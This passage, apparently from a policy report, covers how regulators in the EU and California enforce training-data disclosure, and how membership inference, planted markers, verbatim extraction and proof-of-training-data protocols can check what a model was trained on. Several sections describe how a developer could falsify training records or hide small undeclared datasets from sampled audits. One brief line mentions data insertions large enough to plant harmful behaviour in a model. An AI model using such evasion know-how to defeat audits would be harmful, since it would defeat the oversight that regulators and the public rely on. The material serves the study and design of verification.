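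The AI Office has few people for this work. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that its regulation and compliance team has 34 staff, about one for each company that received a request. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff across the office in the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early enforcement, wants the office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. That focus makes sense for preventing catastrophes, but it would leave less time to read other providers' training summaries.

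### From a request to a fine

In a formal request, the Commission must state the legal basis, the information it requires and a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect or misleading answers. Euractiv reports that if a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request, after which the company risks a fine.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the office to demand access equal to that of the provider's own employees, which can include the model's weights, its source code and the servers that host it. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did. The regulation's examples of access do not include training data. The list is open-ended, and the AI Office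 can separately request documents about the data, but a provider might well argue that evaluating a model does not entitle officials to search the files used to train it.

The next step is corrective measures. For a bad summary, the obvious measure is an order to publish a better one. In serious cases, the Commission can restrict sales of the model in the EU or have it withdrawn. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

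The Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or through negligence. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The same maximum applies to a company that ignores a request for information or answers it falsely.

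In an emergency, the Commission can block a model before opening formal proceedings if there is an apparent breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. It would struggle to justify treating a missing list of datasets as an emergency. A company that wants to delay publishing its summary can therefore expect months of correspondence before it pays any fine, and may decide that the delay is worth it.

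### Postings and penalties in California

Companies were quicker to publish disclosures in California than in the EU, because a developer can comply with California's rules, or at least appear to, with much less detail. OpenAI, for example, named no datasets in its California disclosure, and its category "publicly available information" could include both encyclopaedias and pirated books. Under the EU rules, Hugging Face had to name and link to the large public datasets behind SmolLM3, so readers can inspect them.

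The attorney general would likely enforce AB 2013 through the Unfair Competition Law, under which a court can order a company to comply and impose civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. District attorneys and some city attorneys can bring the same kind of case. Private individuals can sue only if the violation caused them to lose money or property, and a novelist would find it hard to show that a vague summary of training data caused such a loss.

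A single $2,500 penalty is trivial for a large AI company. The total would depend on whether a court counted one violation per model or one per Californian who used it, which AB 2013 does not specify. A court order to publish a fuller document would probably matter more, but the state would first have to persuade a judge that the existing document falls short of a "high-level summary".

### Summaries that are false or incomplete

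An official can see immediately when a company has published no summary, or has answered a question about data by saying only that it obeys the law. The Commission has pursued these breaches first. But the official cannot tell from the summary alone whether a well-written answer is true.

The company in the earlier example had a collection of pirated novels that was too small to need naming on the EU form. If the company left the collection out altogether, the summary would lose perhaps one phrase in the general description of smaller datasets, and nothing in the document would look wrong.

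The grading system from Dublin has the same limitation. Its "correctness" score is supposed to reflect whether information is accurate, but the assessors checked only the published documents, not the datasets. A developer that trained on its customers' emails but falsely ticked "no" under user data could get full marks for that section, because the follow-up questions would no longer apply. A developer that truthfully ticked "yes" but described its products badly would score lower. If regulators judge summaries in the same way, they will give companies a reason to lie.

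Officials can compare the summary with the confidential technical documentation, and a contradiction would be useful evidence. But the same company writes both, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are accurate. Formal requests help somewhat more, because they require specific answers and a false answer carries a fine if someone discovers it.

An employee could reveal that a summary is false through the AI Office's anonymous reporting tool. The tool is open to people who work with providers, such as engineers and contractors, and lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning who the person is. Companies that build products on someone else's model can also complain to the Commission about the model's provider, although they may know little about its training data. The novelist could not report a false summary through the AI Office's complaints tool for the general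 public because, according to Help Net Security, that tool excludes the duties of general-purpose model providers.

The November letter to EU leaders makes a similar criticism of the Act's safety rules. Its signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to develop its own ways of checking claims about computing power, test results and similar matters. For training data, the AI Office could start by using its right to demand access to a model, because evaluators can test the model for traces of particular texts without relying on the company's description of its data.

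## Testing a finished model for undisclosed training data

An outsider who doubts a company's training summary can look for traces of particular texts in the finished model. Researchers have developed statistical tests for single documents and for whole collections, markers that authors can plant in their work before publishing it, and prompts that make a model reproduce passages word for word. All these methods start with a text that the investigator already has and suspects the developer used.

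### Testing a single document

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a particular item was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) developed it to measure how much models leak about their training data. One of the paper's datasets held hospital discharge records, so learning that someone was in the data would reveal that they had been in hospital. Researchers still call these tests "attacks" because the method came from privacy research.

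For a language model, the tester first measures the model's loss on the text. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A probability of 50% means a loss of 0.7, and a probability of 1% means a loss of 4.6. The average loss over all tokens measures how badly the model predicts the text. Training lowers this average for texts in the training data.

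A low loss is not enough to show that the developer used a text, because some texts are easy to predict. Any large model will do well on a standard software licence. The tester therefore compares the loss with a reference, ideally the loss of a similar model that did not train on the text:

score = reference model's loss − tested model's loss

A reference that takes less computation is the size of the text when compressed with an ordinary program such as zlib, since predictable text compresses well. The tester then picks a threshold and reports that the text was in the training data if its score is above the threshold.

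The true positive rate is the share of used texts that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of unused texts that it flags by mistake. Raising the score threshold for flagging a text lowers both rates. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds as the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen used text scores higher than a randomly chosen unused one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

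An investigator also needs to know a test's precision, meaning how often its alarms are correct. Precision depends on the share of the suspected texts that the developer used. Suppose a publisher tests 10,000 articles, of which the developer used 1%, and the test has a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1%. The test flags 10 of the 100 used articles and 99 of the 9,900 unused ones, so only 10 of its 109 alarms, or about 9%, are correct. If the developer had used half of the articles, about 91% of the alarms would be correct. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) re-examined one of the strongest tests and found that the test's precision fell substantially when the researchers assumed realistic shares of used items. The paper recommends using the test's scores to rank items for further investigation.

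### Experiments on language models

Early tests on language models looked much better than they were. A popular benchmark, WikiMIA, mostly rewarded methods for telling old articles from new ones, because it took Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as texts used in training and articles from after the start of 2023 as unused ones. A method called Min-K%, which scores only the least probable tokens in a text, reached an AUC of about 0.7 on it. When Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) tried the method in *LLM Dataset Inference* on used and unused Wikipedia articles from the same period, the AUC fell to about 0.5. Das, Zhang and Tramèr then trained a simple classifier on the articles' words alone, without using any language model. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that their classifier identified 94.7% of the used articles with 5% false positives.

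Most of those early methods avoided training reference models, which takes a lot of computing power. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 of them, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. They used LiRA, which compares the tested model's loss on a text with the losses of models that trained on it and models that did not. LiRA clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 when each model made one pass through the amount of data that scaling laws recommend for its size. Ten passes raised the AUC for one model from 0.573 to 0.797. In one experiment, where half of all the candidate texts were in the training data, 713 of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores were, compared with about 500 expected in a random selection.

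Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran a more tightly controlled experiment on OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data. They paired documents of similar source, length and difficulty and randomly chose one from each pair. They then repeated a 50-billion-token late stage of training with the chosen documents inserted. The institute's own model served as the reference because it was trained on the same data in the same order, without the insertions.

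Training on a document a single time raised the probability of its tokens by about 2% on average. In 85% of the 4,832 document pairs that were new to the model, the inserted document gained more than its partner, but gains varied so much between documents that the test could rarely identify individual inserted documents. Its AUC was 0.767, but at a false positive rate of 1% it caught only 3.8% of the inserted documents, or 8.8% with a refined score that allows for the noise in each document. Nobody investigating a commercial model would have such a good reference model. Without a reference model, no method caught more than 1.6%.

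With a separate threshold for each kind of text, the test caught 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange but only 5.5% of scientific papers. Repetition made papers easier to detect, and the test caught 79% of those that appeared eight times in the training data, although this figure rests on only about 100 pairs. About 89% of the average effect remained after post-training.

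Single documents were also hard to detect in other experiments. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The texts used in training and those left out were matched, where possible, for quality, date and vocabulary. The best methods, including the old comparison with zlib, averaged an AUC of 0.68. The more effective methods reached about 0.9 on school maths problems from a purpose-built dataset. Without the matching, AUCs moved by as much as 0.42, sometimes up and sometimes down. Wang and colleagues tested six methods on Pythia, an older family of models, and none had an AUC significantly above chance.

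Two methods from 2026 have higher reported figures. In *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) train the model further, rewarding it for reconstructing the rest of a text from its opening, because texts from the original training data should be easier to recover. This requires the model's weights. The AUC was 0.92 for scientific papers, but the papers outside the training data were newer than those in it, so part of the result may reflect dates, as it did with WikiMIA. The AUC was 0.61 for Wikipedia articles, where the researchers had matched the two groups more closely.

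*Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model was trained on a given text, using only the text that the model produces. The paper reports an average true positive rate of 42% at a 5% false positive rate on commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. These companies do not publish their training data, so it is hard for outsiders to check which test items were used in training. Even if the reported rates are right, only about 8% of positive results would be correct if the developer had used 1% of the suspected texts.

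### Testing a whole collection

Dataset inference pools the scores of many documents to test whether a developer trained on a collection, such as a newspaper's archive. The combined signal can be strong even when the signal from each document is too weak to show that the model was trained on it.

In the version by Maini and colleagues, the claimant supplies the suspect texts and a comparison set of similar texts that the developer could not have had, such as unpublished drafts. The tester runs 52 membership tests on part of each set and fits a formula that gives more weight to the tests that best separate the two sets. The tester then applies the formula to the remaining texts and checks whether the average scores of the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

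Maini and colleagues tried this test on Pythia models with 20 kinds of text, using up to 1,000 samples of each. The test detected the training data every time and raised no false alarms when neither set had been used in training. Their cut-off was lenient, allowing a false alarm in one test out of ten, but many of the results were far too strong to be luck.

With a nearly perfect reference model, Banaei and colleagues needed 13 pairs of documents for an 80% chance of detecting a collection, at a false positive rate of 5%. They needed 87 pairs when the reference was an earlier public version of the model.

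These numbers depend on a fair comparison. When Banaei and colleagues compared Stack Exchange posts with 13 scientific papers that they had never inserted into the training data, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. The model had trained on many other papers from the same website, which made all such papers easier to predict. On average, this indirect gain was nearly twice as large as the gain from training on the paper itself. Testing more documents would not fix the problem, because the error is in the same direction for every document.

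A collection is also harder to detect when the developer used only part of it. The method in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025), which needs only a model's text output, can fail if the developer used less than half of the suspect texts. *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating what share of a collection a developer used. Its average error was below 10 percentage points for most models, but the tests covered only image generators.

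### Whether the tests can serve as proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that neither kind of test gives convincing evidence that a commercial model was trained on a particular text. An accuser has to show that the result would be unlikely if the developer had not used the text. The direct way is to retrain the model many times without the text and count how often the test still gives a positive result. Outsiders have neither the data nor the money to do this, so they compare the suspect text with other texts instead, and Zhang and colleagues find a flaw in each way of choosing those texts.

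Texts published after the developer stopped collecting data cannot have been used in training, but they cover different events from the texts being tested. Comparing texts from just before and just after that date reduces the difference. This works only for texts from a short period, though, and the developer may have copied the website a year earlier, before any of those texts were published.

Unpublished drafts seem better, but publishing a text changes what else appears on the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on her books would still predict the "Harry Potter" version better, because it would have trained on reviews, fan sites and encyclopaedia articles about him. The test would then give a false positive for a developer that had carefully removed the books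 from its training data.

*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) showed experimentally that membership tests often flag items that were not in the training data but closely resemble items that were. The paper described how a defendant could demonstrate this to a judge to discredit an auditor's evidence.

One way to get the missing comparison texts is to generate them. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) proposes having a neutral arbiter generate text that imitates the author's work, then correct for differences between real and generated text. This also stops a claimant from framing a developer by choosing mismatched drafts. But the correction has to be very accurate, because training on a document has such a small effect. Generated text also could not reproduce the influence that a famous book has had on the rest of the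 web.

The experiment by Banaei and colleagues is a better but narrower reply. With a reference model trained on the same data in a different order, the test kept 92% of its advantage over guessing. Someone who can retrain a similar model can therefore come close to the comparison that Zhang and colleagues want. Such retraining is realistic for open models with published data and training recipes, but not for commercial ones. The objection remains convincing when an outsider accuses a company that keeps its data secret, but it matters less if the investigator only wants a reason to ask the company for its records.

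### Planted markers

Authors can avoid the problem by preparing the test before they publish. Suppose the novelist's publisher makes a list of 1,000 meaningless strings of characters, picks one at random and hides it in the code of every page of its website. When a new model comes out, the publisher measures the model's loss on all 1,000 strings. If the model never trained on the website, the chosen string is no more likely than any other to have the lowest loss, and the chance that it ranks in the lowest 10 is at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%. In general, if N is the number of possible strings and k is the rank that counts as a detection:

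false positive rate ≤ k/N

The publisher does not need to know anything about the rest of the training data, because the 999 unused strings serve as the control group. This works only if the publisher chooses the string at random and the string does not affect what other people write, so it should be meaningless and hidden from readers.

*Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024) tests such strings, as well as a less visible marker that replaces some letters with identical-looking characters from other alphabets. Markers become harder to detect as the training dataset grows, but remain detectable if the model grows with it. Software can also rewrite text to use a secret, randomly chosen set of words slightly more often, and a model trained on enough of this text will use them more often too. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) uses watermarked text to detect whether a developer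 fine-tuned a model on a dataset, and needs only the model's answers.

A marker with a known false positive rate can still fail. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) found that short and medium-length sequences did not help detection even when repeated 100 times, although other traps did. Developers can also remove markers without looking for them. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that deleting repeated sequences from a dataset, a common cleaning step, would remove the repetitions that make a marker detectable. Markers also cannot help with books that are already in circulation.

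### Extracting memorised passages

A model reciting the text is the easiest evidence to explain to a judge. The investigator gives the model the opening of a passage and checks whether it continues word for word. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3 and later models had memorised some books about ten times more extensively than the researchers' worst-case estimates. The researchers reconstructed one highly memorised book from a single opening prompt.

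*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tried to extract 14 books from four commercial models. The output often matched part of the first chapter almost exactly, then diverged from the book. The paper describes its results as a loose lower bound on what the models had memorised.

If a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage, that is strong evidence that the text was in its training data, because a page of a novel could plausibly continue in so many ways that a model would almost never produce the real one by luck. Shorter or more predictable passages are much weaker evidence. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), models correctly continued text that the researchers had filtered out of the training data, including a list of American presidents with their terms of office. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that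 many of the passages OLMo 2 1B can complete are software licences and other boilerplate. Zhang and colleagues recommend relying on outputs of at least two or three sentences that are hard to predict from the prompt. They also warn against using a model's summary of a book as evidence, which some authors did when they sued OpenAI, because the model could have learned the plot from the book's Wikipedia page.

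Even a genuine match shows only that the passage was in the training data, perhaps because a review quoted it. A developer would find it much harder to explain away matches to a whole chapter, or to long passages from the middle of an obscure novel.

A failed extraction proves almost nothing about whether a text was in the training data. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 texts that LiRA had correctly identified as training data, and even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts. Models train on far more text than they can reproduce, and companies can block long quotations in a model's answers.

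### Which disputes the tests can settle

The novelist whose book is in a pirated collection has a strong claim if the model reproduces long passages from it. Reproduction is more likely for a famous book, which may appear in the training data many times. If extraction fails, she could split her 130,000-token novel into about 30 passages and try dataset inference. But passages from one book resemble each other, so 30 of them provide less evidence than 30 separate documents. She would also need comparable unpublished chapters. If her book is obscure and the developer used it once, she may well get no answer. A newspaper that publishes thousands of articles a year is better placed, especially if it starts planting markers now. Either would still have to show that the developer's use of the text was unlawful.

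A regulator can act on weaker evidence, because it can follow up a suspicion with a formal request for information. The EU's AI Office can also demand a model's weights, which would let it run tests that outsiders cannot, including the reconstruction method of Yin and colleagues. The office could rank suspected sources by score and ask the company about the highest-scoring ones.

Markers could also expose a company that trained on customers' emails but ticked "no" on the EU form. Officials could open ordinary accounts, exchange long emails containing random strings, and test the company's next model for those strings. If they detected them, they would have evidence that the company's answer was false, with a known chance of error. If they found nothing, the company might still have used other customers' emails or deleted the repeated strings before training.

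No test of this kind can show that a training summary is complete. Investigators can test only for texts that someone suspects were used, and the training data may contain perhaps 15 trillion tokens. The tests would also miss most of the documents that were used. Even with the nearly perfect reference in the OLMo experiment, the standard test missed 96% of the training documents at a false positive rate of 1%.

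The safety researcher who wants to know whether a company filtered out thousands of virology papers faces the same difficulty. Dataset inference might show that the company trained on them. A negative result would be reassuring only if the researcher had a close reference model and well-matched comparison papers, and even then the company might have used a small share of the collection. The traces that documents leave in a model also fade as training continues. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, documents seen at the beginning of the training stage kept at most about a fifth of their peak effect by the end.

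Even if the exact papers were absent from the training data, the model could still have learned their contents. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that a paraphrase can preserve sensitive information without matching the original text. The company could also have removed every paper and still trained on a textbook, or on another model's output, that explained the same methods. To check a claim that a source was excluded, an investigator needs the developer's records of the training run and a way to confirm that they are genuine.

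## Proving what data went into a training run

A verifier that has a developer's dataset and training records must still confirm that this dataset, and nothing else, produced the model. Repeating the whole run would show this, but *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government that did so routinely would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined. The paper instead proposes a method called proof of training data, in which the developer keeps certain records during training and the verifier repeats only small parts of the run.

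### The protocol

The method relies on cryptographic commitments. A hash function is a program that turns a file of any size into a short code. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same code. A developer can therefore publish the code for its dataset as a commitment and keep the dataset secret. If it later shows a verifier a different dataset, the codes will not match.

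The protocol of Choi and colleagues has five steps:

1. The developer hashes every document in its dataset, joins these codes to a random number, and hashes the result. The final code is called the seed.
2. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order in which the model will see the documents. It also picks out some documents that the developer must not train on.
3. The developer trains the model and saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals. The checkpoints divide the run into segments.
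4. The developer gives the verifier the dataset, the training code and settings, and the checkpoints.
5. The verifier recalculates the seed, checks the starting weights and runs quick tests on every segment. It then re-runs the segments that look suspicious, along with some random ones.

To re-run a segment, the verifier loads the checkpoint at its start, trains on the listed documents in the listed order, and compares the resulting weights with those in the next checkpoint. If the two sets of weights differ by more than a set tolerance, the record may be false.

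The seed stops a developer from inventing a training history for a finished model. The seed is derived from the data, so changing a single letter in one document would change the order of the data throughout the run, and the checkpoints would no longer match that order.

The quick tests use the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just read. For each sampled document, the verifier calculates

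memorisation = average loss on the documents set aside − loss on this document

This figure should jump at the checkpoint just after the model trained on the document. The verifier also measures how far the weights moved in each segment, since an unusually large movement suggests undeclared training.

Choi and colleagues tried this on published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters, and on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 that they trained on 8.8 billion tokens of web text. They then made false records, and the quick tests exposed those that joined two different runs, contained invented checkpoints or listed documents the model had never seen. The memorisation test could not expose undeclared data, because the verifier did not have the extra text to test. But when the researchers added 5% computer code to one of GPT-2's 18 segments, the weights moved noticeably further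 than usual, and re-running the segment confirmed that the record was wrong.

The quick tests use about 1.3% as much computation as the training run when the verifier samples 1% of the documents. Re-running one of the 18 GPT-2 segments would add almost 6%. Choi and colleagues say their method is not provably secure and can miss small additions, so it cannot yet detect copyright violations.

### How many segments to check

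Suppose a fraction f of the segments is false and the verifier re-runs k segments chosen at random. Each one has a probability of 1 − f of being honest, so the chance of finding at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)^k

With 300 checks, the verifier has a 95% chance of catching a developer that falsified 1% of the segments. If the developer falsified 0.01%, the chance is 3%, and the verifier would need about 30,000 checks to reach 95%.

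The company in the earlier example trained on 15 trillion tokens. Suppose it did this in a million steps of 15 million tokens each, and the verifier can re-run any step. Re-running 300 steps would take only 0.03% of the original computation. If the company had left the pirated novels out of its declared dataset, their 13 billion tokens would fill about 870 steps, and the verifier would have a 23% chance of finding at least one of those steps among the 300. Five thousand virology papers of 10,000 tokens each would fill only three or four steps. The verifier's chance of finding one of them would be 0.1%, and raising it to 95% would require re-running more than half of the training run.

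A small hidden dataset is therefore hard to detect, and it may be what a safety researcher is looking for. The quick tests help by directing the verifier to suspicious segments, so it doesn't have to find them by chance. Shorter segments also help, because a small addition changes a larger share of a short segment. But they require storing more checkpoints, and a single copy of a 405-billion-parameter model takes up about 810 gigabytes.

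*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that avoids storing so many copies by recording a compressed "sketch" of the weights at every step. The software also records codes for the data and for the other numbers that the training program carries from one step to the next. It links the records in a chain, so that altering one would break the links after it. While training continues, it replays a random 1% of steps. On a 2-billion-parameter model, this slowed training by at most 19% and used at most 11% more memory.

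In tests that replayed 1% of training steps, the software almost always caught text that had been added, removed or substituted in amounts that earlier research had found were enough to plant harmful behaviour in a model. Choi and colleagues' method did not reliably catch the additions. The records also let a verifier check whether a particular text was used, which would help the novelist, but the check finds only exact matches and would miss a reworded copy.

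Sampling is still a problem, because if each step has a 1% chance of being replayed, three or four false steps will go unnoticed about 96% of the time. The practical version also depends on a scrambled program that runs on the developer's machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot alter it. That assumption may be good enough for the public ranking of research models they have set up, but it is a weak basis for regulating a company with a strong reason to cheat.

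Low detection rates can still deter cheating if the penalty is large. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies a rule from cryptography under which a party that wants to avoid exposure will not cheat if the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the expected gain. At a 3% chance of detection, the penalty must be more than 33 times the gain. A company facing an EU fine of €1.5 billion would then pay only €45 million on average, which it might well accept.

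### Practical obstacles

Two honest runs of the same segment rarely end with identical weights. Chips round numbers after each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Chips that do thousands of calculations at once do not always add the results in the same order. Choi and colleagues allow a tolerance for these differences, but a verifier cannot tell a very small falsehood from this noise.

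Developers can instead force the chips to work in a fixed order. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) reported that this slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100 chips by 1.6% to 8.2%. The slowdown is much greater with one common way of splitting a large model across chips, where the available settings cut communication speed between chips by 64% to 89%.

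Even with exact replay, a mismatch does not prove cheating, because it could also come from a chip error or a fault in the checking software, as Cankaya notes. If the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, false alarms will destroy confidence in the system, but if the verifier accepts "malfunction" as an excuse, the checks will deter nobody. The two sides therefore need to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches.

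The verifier also needs hardware similar to the developer's, which may be too expensive or not for sale. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could instead re-run the chosen segment, saving checkpoints more often. The verifier would then choose a smaller segment within it, and the two would repeat this until the segment was small enough for the verifier to re-run.

Reinforcement learning is harder to verify because the model writes its own attempts during training, so the developer cannot hash them beforehand to produce the seed. Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning from their protocol, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list it as an unsolved problem. A developer could hash each batch of attempts as the model produced it, but a verifier would then have to check that the model at that stage wrote those attempts and that the scoring program gave them the claimed scores.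 Liu and Sharma believe their step-by-step records could cover any self-contained rule for updating a model's weights, but they tested the records only on ordinary language model training.

Synthetic data causes a different problem because a proof of training data shows which tokens a developer used, but not where they came from. If an unreleased model wrote some of the data, the verifier would need evidence that the model wrote it and a proof of that model's own training data, to rule out the virology papers as an indirect source. Similarly, a proof for a fine-tuned model covers only the fine-tuning unless the developer can also produce one for the original model.

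A proof also can't show that a developer had permission to use its data. Widely used datasets have ambiguous or missing licensing information, according to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), so a company could prove exactly which data it used without knowing who owned it.

### Keeping the data secret

The protocol of Choi and colleagues gives the verifier the company's data, code and weights, and assumes that the verifier will keep them safe. Developers have three main ways to prove a claim while revealing less:

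| Method | Cost | What the verifier learns | What the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | About 1,000 times the duration of a fine-tuning step | Whether the claim is true, and usually the training method | The cryptography |
| Record signed by secure hardware | Low once the chips exist | Codes for the software and data | The chip's manufacturer |
| Auditors on the premises | Staff, a secure room and some re-running | Whatever the two sides agree to disclose | The auditors and their equipment |

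A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a calculation was performed correctly without revealing the private inputs. The developer first commits to its data and weights. It then expresses each training step as a set of equations and answers random mathematical challenges, which it would almost certainly fail if any of the equations did not hold. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer proves that the committed data produced the committed weights, and can then answer an auditor's questions about the hidden data and prove that the answers are true. In principle, the novelist could learn whether her book was in the dataset without seeing the rest.

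The obstacle is the time needed to produce a proof. The largest model for which researchers have proved any training has 13 billion parameters, and they proved only single fine-tuning steps. In *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), each step used one text and changed only a small set of parameters added to the model. For models with 3 billion to 13 billion parameters, each proof took 122 to 249 seconds, plus up to 554 seconds for the commitments. Checking a proof took less than 4 seconds. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) estimates that the proofs take about 1,000 times as long as the steps themselves.

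At 249 seconds per step, one chip would need nearly eight years to prove the million steps in the example. The actual time would be far longer, because each step would use thousands of texts and change every weight in the model.

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that these proofs hide the data and the model but not the training procedure, which is often a trade secret. They can't hide the procedure because the verifier has to know which one the developer claims to have followed.

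Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think developers could avoid most of this cost by proving only random samples. In their design, the developer publishes codes for its data before training and for intermediate results during it, while separate devices record the traffic between servers. The auditor then picks some of the results, and the developer proves that it calculated them correctly without revealing its procedure. The researchers estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B and that a deployable prototype would take about three years. Nobody has built the system, and the paper lists 13 unsolved problems.

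Their design would also let a company prove that a public filter flagged less than a certain share of its data. This is close to what the safety researcher wants to know about the virology papers. The proof would use only a sample of the dataset, however, so it could show that the share was small but not that it was zero.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed by proving facts about the finished model instead of the training run. The developer commits to the model, an auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the main calculations took 131 seconds, regardless of how long training had lasted. This could let outsiders run membership tests without seeing the weights, but it does not show what the model was trained on or make the tests more reliable.

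Secure hardware is much faster. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside the chip, along with a protected area that even the chip's owner should not be able to read. The chip can hash the software and data it receives and sign the result with the key. It can do this for all the data, not just a sample, so a complete set of signed records from every chip in the training run could reveal even three or four undeclared steps.

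The verifier has to trust the manufacturer and the security of the chip, since anyone who extracted the key could forge records. A regulator checking a company in its own country may accept this, but rival governments probably would not. Cankaya doubts that they would trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments, or even their own. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that existing AI chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

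One proposal would put a separate processor next to each AI chip inside a tamper-proof case. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the processor would record the amount of computation and codes for the training data, and would erase its secrets if someone tried to open the case. Estimates of how long development would take vary widely, though they cover different hardware. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that, with funding, engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect custom chips for verification to take six to ten years.

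Auditors who work on the developer's premises can do more with existing technology. In Cankaya's design for rival governments, devices on the network cables record what the chips are doing, and only hashes of those records leave the site. The verifier later picks some of the hashes, and the developer brings the matching files into a room with no outside connection. Computers there repeat the work and report only what the two sides have agreed to disclose. The target cost is below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%.

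This reduces the need for new chips but requires extensive physical access. Scher and Thiergart think inspections can often make up for missing technology, but they call computing facilities that both sides trust "a tall order". Baker and colleagues list small, jointly secured clusters among the things governments still need to build.

A domestic regulator has an easier job, because the company must obey its orders and the law can require the regulator to keep secrets. Its auditors could choose random segments of the training run and watch the company re-run them on its own chips. If the re-runs show that the dataset is genuine, searching it is a much better way to check what the model was trained on than any test of the finished model.

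Auditors can properly verify what data went into a training run only if the developer committed to its data before training and saved checkpoints during it. Neither the EU form nor AB 2013 requires either step. A developer that kept no such records cannot create equally convincing ones afterwards, so for many existing models investigators will have to rely on statistical tests and the company's own account. Legislators could avoid this problem in future by requiring developers to deposit a hash of the dataset before each large run, which would cost very little and would not reveal the data.

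## Removing dangerous material from training data

Some proposals go beyond disclosure and would require developers to leave certain material out of their training data. Supporters hope that a model that never learned the relevant biology will be much less help to someone making a biological weapon. Clause 13 of ControlAI's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would make leaving out such material a legal duty in the United Kingdom.

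The clause requires the home secretary to write regulations to keep AI systems from getting materially better at "precursor skills", which the bill treats as signs of approaching superintelligence. It names four: attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological or nuclear weapons, in each case without meaningful human direction. Under clause 13(4), developers would have to filter their training data to reduce material that builds these skills, avoid rewarding the skills during training, and identify and manage other abilities that could carry over into them.

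A developer that broke the regulations without a reasonable excuse would commit an offence and face a fine, up to a maximum set by later regulations. The home secretary would first have to give Parliament evidence that the precautions are adequate and go no further than necessary, and would have to review that evidence at least every six months. The evidence so far is encouraging for removing biological knowledge but much weaker for removing hacking knowledge.

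### Filtering biology out of a language model

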